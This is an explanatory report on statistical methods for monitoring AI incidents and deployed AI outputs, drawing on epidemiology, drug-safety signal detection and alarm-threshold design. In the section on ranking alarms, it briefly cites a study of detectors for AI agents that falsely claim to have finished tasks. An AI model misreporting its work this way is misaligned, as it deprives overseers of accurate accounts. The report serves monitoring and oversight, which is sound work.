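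An incident need not involve a failure of the AI. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) concerns a police officer who reportedly used a license-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, and the software may have worked correctly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and extent of harm is unavoidable in such records.

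### Correcting for reporting delay

Incident databases undercount recent months because some incidents have not been added yet. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gives 346 incidents for 2025, while Help Net Security gives 362, probably because editors kept adding cases from that year. Counting new entries as new incidents can make recent months look too busy. Editors added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, in *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026). But the dates of entry differ from the dates of the incidents, so this 37% increase partly reflects how quickly editors worked.

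*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Sophia Abraham, Taiye Chen and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to correct counts of public incident reports. They adjust first for delay, then exposure, then media attention, and sort each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

The correction for delay, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, divides the count by the share of incidents that the database usually holds by that point:

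estimated count = recorded count / share usually recorded by now

If a database has 6 recorded incidents for a month and usually holds 40% of a month's eventual total by that point, the estimated total is 15. Chance variation in the recorded count makes that estimate uncertain by about 6 either way. The 40% can also be wrong. If reporting has sped up and the database already holds 60%, the estimate should be 10.

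Reporting speed changes over time. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found delays of several years for some incidents before 2019, but a median of one day after 2021. For autonomous vehicles, the curve they fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the 170-day average. They limit the correction for deepfakes to a factor of five, which prevents absurd estimates for the latest month but may leave them too low. No such correction can recover incidents that nobody reports.

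### A check against mandatory reports

Autonomous vehicles offer a rare chance to test an incident database. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which spanned July 2014 to February 2025 and were covered in 565 news reports.

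The two records overlap for 74 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although the paper counts 85. The database had zero to four incidents a month, and the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly numbers was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

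The researchers then assigned a phase to each month from each record separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the state's record had at least one in every month. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched. About 8 would be expected to match by chance, so agreement was still poor.

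A search for change dates with PELT gave slightly better results. It found three dates in the database and five in the state's record, and two of these, February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both. Randomly placed dates would match this well less than 1% of the time, but the November 2024 match is near the end of both series, where change dates are least reliable.

The clearest failure involves the robotaxi company Cruise, which stopped its driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. State records show that Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the autonomous-vehicle signal in the incident database rose because the suspension drew news coverage. The study did not adjust the vehicle data for media coverage, on the grounds that such spikes are short and do not bias reporting systematically, but this example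 suggests that they can reverse the apparent direction of a change.

The database can still be useful for studying severe harm. The state has to record a scraped bumper that a newspaper would ignore, so the two sources partly measure different things.

Dividing incident counts by mileage gives outsiders a little more information. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was essentially flat. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, which would add up to about 1.1 over the four years. But the p-value is 0.274, so a slope at least this steep would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the true rate were constant. Abraham and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that deployment, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents.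 The data are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. The incidents also come from several states, while the mileage covers only California.

### What expert judgment added

Abraham and colleagues conclude that an incident database needs a human reader who knows the field. To show this, they set aside incidents with Teslas, which had human supervision, and read the remaining reports for signs of new deployments. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022, and the Cruise pedestrian case of October 2023. They say that this reading recovered two of the most important boundaries in the state's data. The nearest boundaries in that data are December 2021, six months before the Cruise crash, and August 2023, two months before the pedestrian case.

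This is weak evidence for expert panels. The readers were the researchers, who had the state's records for the same study, and there was no independent panel to compare them with. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents follow miles driven. That may be reasonable for cars, but an investigator usually wants to know whether the system got worse, and the method assumes that it rarely does. The researchers acknowledge that the method found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. In their abstract for a 2026 conference, they describe the contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

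They have a good reason to want more structure. In a February 2026 roundup, Atherton called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". The source was an informal blog post about three months of new entries.

### Deepfakes and a stand-in for exposure

Nobody has to report deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people make them. For its second case, the study took 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and built a stand-in for exposure from GitHub, where users can mark software they like with a star. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months. Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term, supplied a measure of publicity. A negative binomial regression then predicted each month's incidents:

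log(expected incidents) = log(star index) + b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches for "deepfake"

The remaining signal is the logarithm of the recorded count divided by the predicted one. PELT detected a rise in its average in March 2022 that lasted for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues call this an irreversible move from a dormant state to an endemic one, and connect it with the release of easy-to-use face-swapping tools such as Roop.

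They tested how much the result depends on their choices, and the date turns out to depend on them a good deal.

| Version of the analysis | Date of the main rise |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, stars halve in 24 months | March 2022 |
| Comparison of half-lives, 24 months | September 2021 |
| Comparison of half-lives, 12 months | February 2022 |
| Comparison of half-lives, 6 months | February 2022 |
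| Main analysis, with a lower penalty for extra changes | January 2023 |

In the last version, the signal from October 2021 to December 2022 was no higher than in 2017–2020. The database recorded 0.7 deepfake incidents a month over those 15 months, and 6.7 a month from January 2023. The paper's appendix describes Roop as the tool behind a "2023 viral explosion", which fits a rise starting in January 2023, not October 2021.

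The break in March 2022 is also partly the end of a dip. The researchers standardized the signal to average zero over the whole period, so stretches below zero have to be balanced by stretches above it. The signal was about average before July 2020, averaged −0.83 standard deviations from then to February 2022, and averaged +0.43 afterward. Most of the early months had no incidents, so taking the logarithm requires adding a constant, which can affect the signal. The researchers also rejected a regression that fitted the counts better, because it left a signal too smooth for PELT to work on. They report that the two-state pattern survives with the better fit.

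Changes in collection may also have shifted the date of the jump in reports. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a 2022 drop in the number of reports the database took in to limits in data collection, not to fewer incidents. Some of the 2023 jump could therefore reflect collection recovering.

All of these tests use the same eight tools. They vary how quickly stars are discounted over time, but they don't test whether stars are a good measure of use. Stars show what developers like, and many people who make deepfakes may use commercial apps that have no stars. The choice of usage measure matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, yet the adjusted signal was back near its average because the star index had grown so much. The researchers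 leave open whether the risk per user fell or the star index just grew faster than the incident count. If incidents rise from 7 to 13 a month, the adjusted rate falls by 7% when the usage measure doubles but rises by 24% when it grows by half.

Controlling for search interest in the regression may also remove some of the effect of real harm along with that of publicity, because a wave of serious deepfakes makes people search for the word. Google Flu Trends' correction for news coverage carried the same risk.

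The study's tests of policies have the same problems. It attributes a significant fall in risk to a TikTok rule change in August 2020 by comparing the three months before the change with the three months after, but the database was then recording only about one deepfake incident every three or four months. The deepfake case does show that recorded incidents became much more common after 2022, but this was already clear from the raw counts.

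### Which denominator?

Santoro, who advised on the project, argues that autonomous vehicles are the exception because both crashes and miles driven can be observed. For most other uses of AI, nobody has agreed on what to count. For deepfakes, the denominator might be the number of synthetic files made, the number of people exposed to them, or the number of situations in which a deepfake could do harm.

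An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use systems that track job applicants, but this adoption figure cannot serve as the denominator for an incident rate. A regulator would need the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped, which employers do not have to disclose.

Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their records marked them, which Santoro thinks better logging could achieve. Counting patient encounters in which some AI was active would be easier, but it would treat a trivial use of AI the same as one that drove the diagnosis. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an acceptable average can hide a group that fares badly. Even a perfectly measured rate would not show that AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

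### Dividing by the news

The OECD compares AI incidents with the number of AI-related news events its monitor already collects. The monitor draws on Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event. Language models then identify which AI-related events describe an actual harm (an incident) or a potential one (a hazard). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports that about 1,000 AI events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, or 1%, although a note on the same page gives an average of 30 a day.

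In a conference talk, OECD staff reported that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related events stays stable (OECD, 2026). However, according to the monitor's front page, the share has fallen.

The ratio of incidents to all AI news events corrects for growing press interest if coverage of AI harm and of other AI news grows in the same proportion. Suppose the press covers 30,000 AI events a month, 300 of them incidents. If editors hire more technology reporters and all coverage grows by half, there will be 450 incidents among 45,000 events, and the share correctly stays at 1%. But if the extra 15,000 events are all about stock prices and product launches, the share falls to 0.67% although AI is no safer. A stable share therefore means that reported incidents have grown no faster than AI news, but harm per use may still have changed, because the number of news events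 is a poor measure of how many people use AI or for what.

Changes in method can affect both parts of the ratio. Before November 2024, the monitor used an older classifier and a broader definition, which included "deviations from expected performance" (the OECD's *Event Registry data*). The OECD is relabeling the older entries to match. The monitor is also likely to give an event a second entry when articles about it appear more than four days later.

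*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), also from the OECD, sorts the entries into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some and shrinking for others. As with shares of flagged outputs, a shrinking share does not necessarily mean less harm.

### Disproportionality analysis

For decades, drug regulators have received reports of side effects without knowing how many patients took each drug, so they cannot calculate how often a side effect occurs (*Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025)). They instead use disproportionality analysis to check whether one complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product.

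| | This complaint | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| This product | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the complaint's share for the product by its share for all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

In this invented example, a consumer agency receives 400 reports about chatbot A, of which 40 concern made-up legal citations. It also receives 1,600 reports about other chatbots, of which 60 concern the same problem. The shares are 10% and 3.75%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is about 2.7.

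*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) defines the ratio the other way around, comparing the product's share of this complaint with its share of other complaints, which gives 2.1. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) avoids the ambiguity because it is the same in both directions:

ROR = ad / bc = (40 × 1,540) / (360 × 60) = 2.85

Its 95% confidence interval is

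exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

or 1.9 to 4.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An agency that tests every complaint for every product needs a stricter rule. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of a muscle disorder, requires the interval to lie above 1, more than 100 reports of the disorder for the drug, and a p-value below 0.01 after correction for the number of drugs.

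Growth in use does not change the ratio as long as the new users report the same mix of problems, but publicity does change it. In every row below, chatbot A makes up citations at the same rate per conversation.

| Situation | A: citations / all reports | Others: citations / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 / 400 | 60 / 1,600 | 2.7 |
| A's users and reports double | 80 / 800 | 60 / 1,600 | 2.7 |
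| News story on A's made-up citations | 120 / 480 | 60 / 1,600 | 6.7 |
| News story on a privacy leak at A | 40 / 800 | 60 / 1,600 | 1.3 |
| News story on a rival's made-up citations | 40 / 400 | 260 / 1,800 | 0.7 |

The third row is an example of what drug-safety researchers call notoriety bias. A story prompts 80 users to report citations they would otherwise have ignored, and the ratio more than doubles. The distortion in the last two rows is harder to notice, because publicity about something else makes a real signal disappear. The agency can calculate the ratio separately for reports that arrived before the story, and it should merge reports that repeat the same case, as the rhabdomyolysis study did.

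The PRR also compares the mix of complaints about products, not their safety. A chatbot that fails twice as often as its rivals at everything would have a PRR of 1 for every complaint. A chatbot popular with lawyers would have a high PRR for bad citations even if it made up citations no more often than its rivals do in legal work.

Published uses of the method on AI incidents are hard to find. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) comes close. It proposes a way to identify systemic harms from individual reports, and cites the US vaccine-safety reporting system and the AI Incident Database.

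The existing databases are poorly suited to this method, since most of the 346 incidents that Voice&Data describes for 2025 name no AI system. ChatGPT appears in 35, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. These counts don't show which chatbot is safer, because ChatGPT may simply have more users. They are also too small to divide by type of complaint. The rhabdomyolysis study requires 100 reports for a single side effect, and ChatGPT has only 35 for all its problems together. An agency that collected complaints directly from users, with the product's name on each, could use the method much sooner.

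## How are alarm thresholds set and detectors tested?

An agency that tests every complaint for every chatbot will get some false alarms, and so will an operator that monitors thousands of segments. How many depends on the alarm threshold. To choose one, the operator needs to know the detection delay and three other measures of how a detector performs:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that trigger an alarm.
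- The false alarm rate is the share of normal periods that trigger one.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that come from a real failure.

A detector's measured sensitivity depends on whether the analyst counts outbreak weeks or whole outbreaks. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (2017) tested 21 disease outbreak detectors in simulation. The flexible Farrington algorithm raised an alarm in 20.5% of outbreak weeks but detected 43.3% of outbreaks, because one alarm at any time during an outbreak counted as detecting it.

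### Ten thousand series

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 series every day with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. That produces 10 false alarms a day, or 70 a week. If one real cluster arises each week and the detector catches it 80% of the time, the PPV is

0.8 / (0.8 + 70) = about 1%

The table shows the operator's options for dealing with this. It assumes normally distributed counts and a cluster with a daily excess of 3.9 standard deviations, which a 0.1% threshold catches 80% of the time.

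| Rule | False alarms per week | Real clusters caught per week | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 series, 0.1% threshold | 70 | 0.80 | 1% |
| 1,000 series, 0.1% threshold | 7 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 10,000 series, 0.001% threshold | 0.7 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 10,000 series, 0.1% threshold on two consecutive days | 0.07 | 0.64 | 90% |

The second row works only if the cluster falls in one of the series the operator kept. The last row looks best, but it detects only clusters that last at least two days, adds a day to the delay, and assumes that chance excesses on neighboring days are independent. In practice, baseline errors often last for days, so the PPV would be lower.

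*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that monitors about 800,000 series, such as processor use and response times, for slowdowns caused by code changes. The paper reports that 99.7% of the alarms from a typical change-point method would be false in Meta's environment, mostly because of temporary problems such as server failures and load spikes. The system therefore keeps monitoring a series for some hours to see whether it recovers. It also merges alarms that probably share a cause.

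Another of its filters deals with something like a mix shift. When engineers move code from one part of a program to another, the second part seems to slow down although the total running time is unchanged. Such moves accounted for 34% of the slowdowns detected in individual parts of programs. The system dismisses them by checking whether the running time of the larger unit containing both parts has changed. An AI operator could use the same check when the flagged rate rises in one segment just as traffic moves there from another.

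### Controlling the share of false alarms

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for many tests, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 series and a 5% error rate, each series would need a p-value below 0.0005% to trigger an alarm, and the detector would catch the cluster in the example only 31% of the time.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The operator sorts the p-values of all m series from smallest to largest and finds the largest position i at which

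p-value at position i ≤ (i / m) × α

where α is the acceptable false discovery rate. Every series up to that position raises an alarm. With 10,000 series and α = 20%, the limit starts at 0.002% and grows by 0.002% with each position.

| Position | p-value | Limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% | 0.002% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.004% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.007% | 0.006% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0075% | 0.008% | Yes |
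| 5 | 0.04% | 0.010% | No |

The third series raises an alarm although it is above its own limit, because the fourth is below its limit.

*Bon-EV*, a paper on testing many genes at once, notes that the procedure controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or positively correlated. Many AI series are positively correlated because they overlap. For example, counts of all Spanish conversations and of Spanish conversations in the mobile app will usually rise together. The guarantee holds for such series, but only on average, and false alarms come in bunches. Shares that sum to one are negatively correlated, so the guarantee does not cover them.

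Running the procedure every day causes more trouble. On a day when no series has a real cluster, every alarm is false, and with α = 20% the procedure raises at least one alarm on about a fifth of such days. If one real cluster occurs each week and lasts a day, the other six days produce at least 1.2 false alarms a week on average. The procedure would catch the real cluster about 43% of the time, so at most a quarter of the alarms over the year would be real. The false discovery rate would still be within its limit every day, because a day without alarms counts as zero.

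*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) proposes rules that limit the share of alarms that are false over a continuing sequence of tests. The rules are designed to keep detecting failures when failures are extremely rare and each result depends on earlier ones, conditions under which previous rules performed poorly. Less frequent testing also helps. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* combines the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with CUSUM-type charts updated quarterly. On past British data, the method identified three poorly performing brands of hip socket before the national registry listed them as outliers.

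An operator can also control the number of false alarms instead of the share of alarms that are false. If each of 10,000 series has a false alarm once every 10,000 days on average, staff will have about one a day to dismiss.

### Ranking alarms

Staff who can investigate only five alarms a day need to know which five. England's disease surveillance system ranks them by an exceedance score:

score = (observed − expected) / (alarm limit − expected)

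A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. Suppose a large segment has 300 flagged conversations, with 200 expected and a limit of 269. Its score is 100/69, or 1.4. A small segment with 7 flagged, 1 expected and a limit of 4.1 scores 6/3.1, or 1.9, so it ranks higher despite having only six extra conversations. The score measures how surprising a count is, so the operator also has to consider how many people are affected and how badly each failure could hurt them. Six extra answers that encourage self-harm deserve attention before 100 garbled recipes. For the most harmful categories, the operator can also set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

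Ranking also works for single outputs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests detectors for cases in which an AI agent wrongly claims to have finished a task. When reviewers read the 10% of cases with the highest scores, a small trained classifier found 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best language model judge. Half of the cases the classifier selected were false alarms. About 7% of cases in these benchmark tasks were false claims. If the share in real use were a tenth of that, the same threshold would still find 72% of them, but only about 9% of the selected cases would be false claims.

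### Outbreaks added to real data

Measuring a detector's sensitivity requires knowing when outbreaks happened, which is rarely clear from real surveillance data. A small rise in counts may be an outbreak or chance, and these borderline cases are where detectors disagree. Researchers therefore add known outbreaks to background data, as Tokars and colleagues did.

In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) tested detectors on real outbreaks added to real background counts. They fitted a regression to each disease's weekly counts from England and Wales for 1991–2011, replaced unusually high weeks with random ordinary values, and repeated this until no extreme weeks remained. This gave one series of normal counts and another of outbreaks. They then moved the outbreaks forward by twelve months, so that they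 stayed in the same season, and added them back to the normal counts.

Of the 2,304 diseases with enough history, 959 had enough cases to test. The table compares the original Farrington algorithm with two newer versions that calculate the alarm limit in different ways.

| Measure | Original | Quasi-Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate per week | 1.63% | 0.87% | 0.76% |
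| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Detected, weighted by number of cases | 70.7% | 67.3% | 67.4% |
| Outbreaks of 7 weeks or more detected | 83% | 81% | 83% |

With 959 series, the newer versions would raise roughly 7 or 8 false alarms a week instead of 16. (The paper's conclusion swaps the false alarm rates of the two newer versions.) They took over 2.4 weeks on average to detect outbreaks of eleven weeks or more, compared with 1.3 for the old version. Public Health England adopted the negative binomial version anyway, because false alarms had limited the usefulness of the old one. Enki and colleagues acknowledge that their way of separating outbreaks from normal counts resembles the algorithms under test, so it would favor those algorithms over a very different kind of detector.

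The 2017 simulation generated its backgrounds from a formula, with 42 combinations of trend, season and variability, and added outbreaks of different sizes. The table shows six of the 21 methods.

| Method | False alarm rate | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial regression with seasonal terms | 0.7% | 45% | 36% | 68% |
| Flexible Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% | 58% |
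| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| C2 | 8.5% | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| C3 | 7.4% | 54% | 9% | 25% |
| CUSUM on a regression baseline | 44.2% | 84% | 74% | 10% |

No method was reliable enough alone, so the researchers recommend trying combinations. The CUSUM's poor result is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because they used the software's default settings and did not adjust the methods to have equal false alarm rates. The PPVs are higher than they would be in most uses, since 6.2% of the test weeks belonged to outbreaks. If only one week in 1,000 did, the best PPV in the table would fall from 68% to about 3%.

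Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, made the methods comparable by setting every detector to raise one alarm per 100 days on the original data. The data were daily visits to nine emergency departments in King County, Washington, for four kinds of illness that averaged 60, 35, 10 and 2 visits a day. They then simulated 310 outbreaks and started each on every other day of 2004. They call the alarm setting an alert rate instead of a false alarm rate because the original data surely contained real outbreaks, such as influenza.

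A regression with terms for weekday, month and holidays detected 54% of the outbreaks, compared with 34–39% for C1, C2 and C3, and 41% and 45% for two exponentially weighted averages. The regression probably detected more because visits followed a strong weekly cycle that the other methods did not account for. But when influenza-like illness averaged 35 visits, the regression detected a one-day surge of 20 extra visits less than half the time.

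Jackson and colleagues also noticed that their scoring can credit a detector for a long outbreak it did not detect. If chance alarms occur once per 100 days on average, a 32-day outbreak has about a 28% chance of including at least one.

Tests that use outbreaks confirmed by field staff are smaller. In *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System*, Alsentzer, Ballard and colleagues (2020) ran three detectors on diarrhea cases at Peruvian naval sites. All three caught all six confirmed outbreaks, but 54–70% of their signals were false. Six outbreaks are too few to rank the detectors, and the researchers had tuned them on one of the five test sites.

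### What should carry over to AI

The general trade-off should hold for AI traffic, and positive predictive value (PPV) should also be low when failures are rare. Regression should outperform a short moving window wherever usage has a weekly cycle. Slow and small failures will probably be the hardest to detect, as they were in King County.

The exact percentages will not carry over to AI systems, because they depend on the size and shape of the simulated outbreaks. A software fault should be easier to detect than a disease outbreak, because it often starts at full strength and stays until someone repairs it, while outbreaks usually rise and fall. The studies also used raw counts rather than rates, so they do not show how well a detector works when traffic doubles after a launch.

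In King County, the regression detected 85% of outbreaks in the illness with 2 visits a day but 28% in the one with 60, because the same number of extra cases is easier to see against a small background. This pattern could reverse for AI systems, where a fault usually affects a share of outputs rather than a fixed number. A 25% rise is about 0.4 standard deviations on a count of 2 and 1.9 on a count of 60, so busy segments should be easier to monitor.

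### The same test on AI logs

An operator could run this kind of test on its own stored conversations:

1. It collects outputs that reviewers have confirmed as failures, such as replies with stray Thai characters.
2. It picks one segment and a random starting hour, and from then on replaces a known share of the replies with failures. Replacing replies instead of adding them leaves the exposure unchanged.
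3. It runs the usual classifier over the altered logs, so that failures the classifier misses count against the system.
4. It repeats this with other segments, shares and starting times, and records whether and when each detector raised an alarm.

Suppose a segment has 20,000 conversations a day and 40 are normally flagged. If the operator replaces 0.2% of the replies with failures and the classifier catches 80% of them, 32 extra conversations will be flagged, which is five standard deviations above normal. At 0.05%, the excess would be 8, or 1.3 standard deviations. The useful result is a curve showing the chance of detection at each share of replaced replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports such curves for a different problem, detecting a provider that secretly answers some requests with another model.

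The operator also needs periods without failures, during which any alarm counts as false. Past launches and holidays are the most useful because they change usage sharply. But an old launch may have had a fault that nobody noticed, so reviewers should first check a sample of its outputs. Without that check, the operator can report only an alert rate, as Jackson and colleagues did.

Thresholds should come from different launches than the ones in the test. In an experiment on three training runs of a small model, *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) set thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations using two healthy runs and applied them to the third. There was a false alarm whichever run was held out, because healthy runs differed from one another by more than each varied on its own. Launches may differ in the same way.

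To score detection delay, the operator must decide how to count missed failures. Suppose detector A catches nine of ten injected failures after an average of three days, and detector B catches five after one day. B looks faster if the operator averages only the failures each detector caught. If every failure lasts 14 days and a miss counts as 14 days, A averages 4.1 days and B averages 7.5. The operator should also record how many conversations each failure reached before the alarm, since a day's delay matters more in a busy segment.

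### What developers and researchers have published

A search of research preprints found no test that injects failures into a deployed AI system's logs and scores how well cluster detectors find them. It also found no false alarm rate reported by a developer for output monitoring. The search did not cover developers' websites or the news, so such figures may exist.

The nearest production figure comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and gives a false alarm rate of 11.0% for generative AI services, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. This appears to be the share of recorded incidents that turned out to be false, not the share of normal days with an alarm, so it can't be used in the calculation for 10,000 series. Most of the incidents concerned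 slow service or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved wrong or poor outputs. People, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that many monitors were adapted from tools for other services and did not fit AI well.

Researchers have measured detection delay on simulated streams. In the language-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the alarm came about 220 steps after the failure rate passed its limit, roughly 30 steps sooner than with a rival method. False alarms stayed below the target of 15%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares monitors that track a model as it works on a single math problem. The E-valuator monitors caught more wrong solutions than simple thresholds, but much later. Neither result shows how quickly an operator would notice a cluster among millions of conversations.

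### Checking an alarm

*Lean back and wait for the alarm?* (Schröder, Peña Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff at the Charité hospital in Berlin check a suspicious group of infections. Doctors first review the patients' records, then take further samples from patients and the surroundings, and finally test whether the bacteria are clones of one another. If they are not, the staff record a false alarm.

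An AI operator can also start with the checks that need only logs. In an invented example, a segment has 300 flagged conversations where the baseline predicts 200, an excess of seven standard deviations.

| Check | Finding | Flagged | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Denominator | A logging fault lost a sixth of the conversation records | 300 | 240 | 60 |
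| Classifier version | The version from last week flags 30 fewer of the same outputs | 270 | 240 | 30 |
| Mix | More companionship chats than usual | 270 | 250 | 20 |
| Duplicates | One script produced 15 of the flags | 255 | 250 | 5 |

The remaining excess of 5 is well within chance. If a large excess had remained, reviewers would have to read the outputs. They could take 100 flagged conversations from that day and 100 from a normal week, shuffled together so that they don't know which is which. If they confirm 40 of the 100 from the normal week, the 200 flags on a normal day contain about 80 real failures. If they confirm only 27 of the 100 from the day of the alarm, that day's 300 flags contain about 81, so the classifier has become less accurate and the model has not become worse. If they confirm 40 again, the day had about 120 real failures, and engineers should look for what these have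 in common, such as a server type, and replay the prompts.

When a failure could be dangerous, staff should read a few outputs immediately and check the logs afterward. They should also be cautious about dismissing an excess even if a check explains it. A fault can itself cause retries, which look like duplicates, or drive away some users, which looks like a mix shift.

A sudden drop in flagged outputs also needs checking. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* describes a US disease surveillance system that tests only for high counts, because low ones usually mean that a clinic was closed or a system failed. An AI operator, however, may need to detect that kind of system failure. A broken classifier may flag nothing, and *Evaluation Blindness* warns that ordinary software monitoring can miss this.

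Staff who record the outcome of every check will gradually learn the PPV of their alarms, but their estimate will be too high if they investigate only the most convincing ones. Enki and colleagues mention the same bias in disease surveillance, where officials never investigate some genuine outbreaks. Operators can reduce this bias by also checking a few randomly chosen alarms from among the least convincing.
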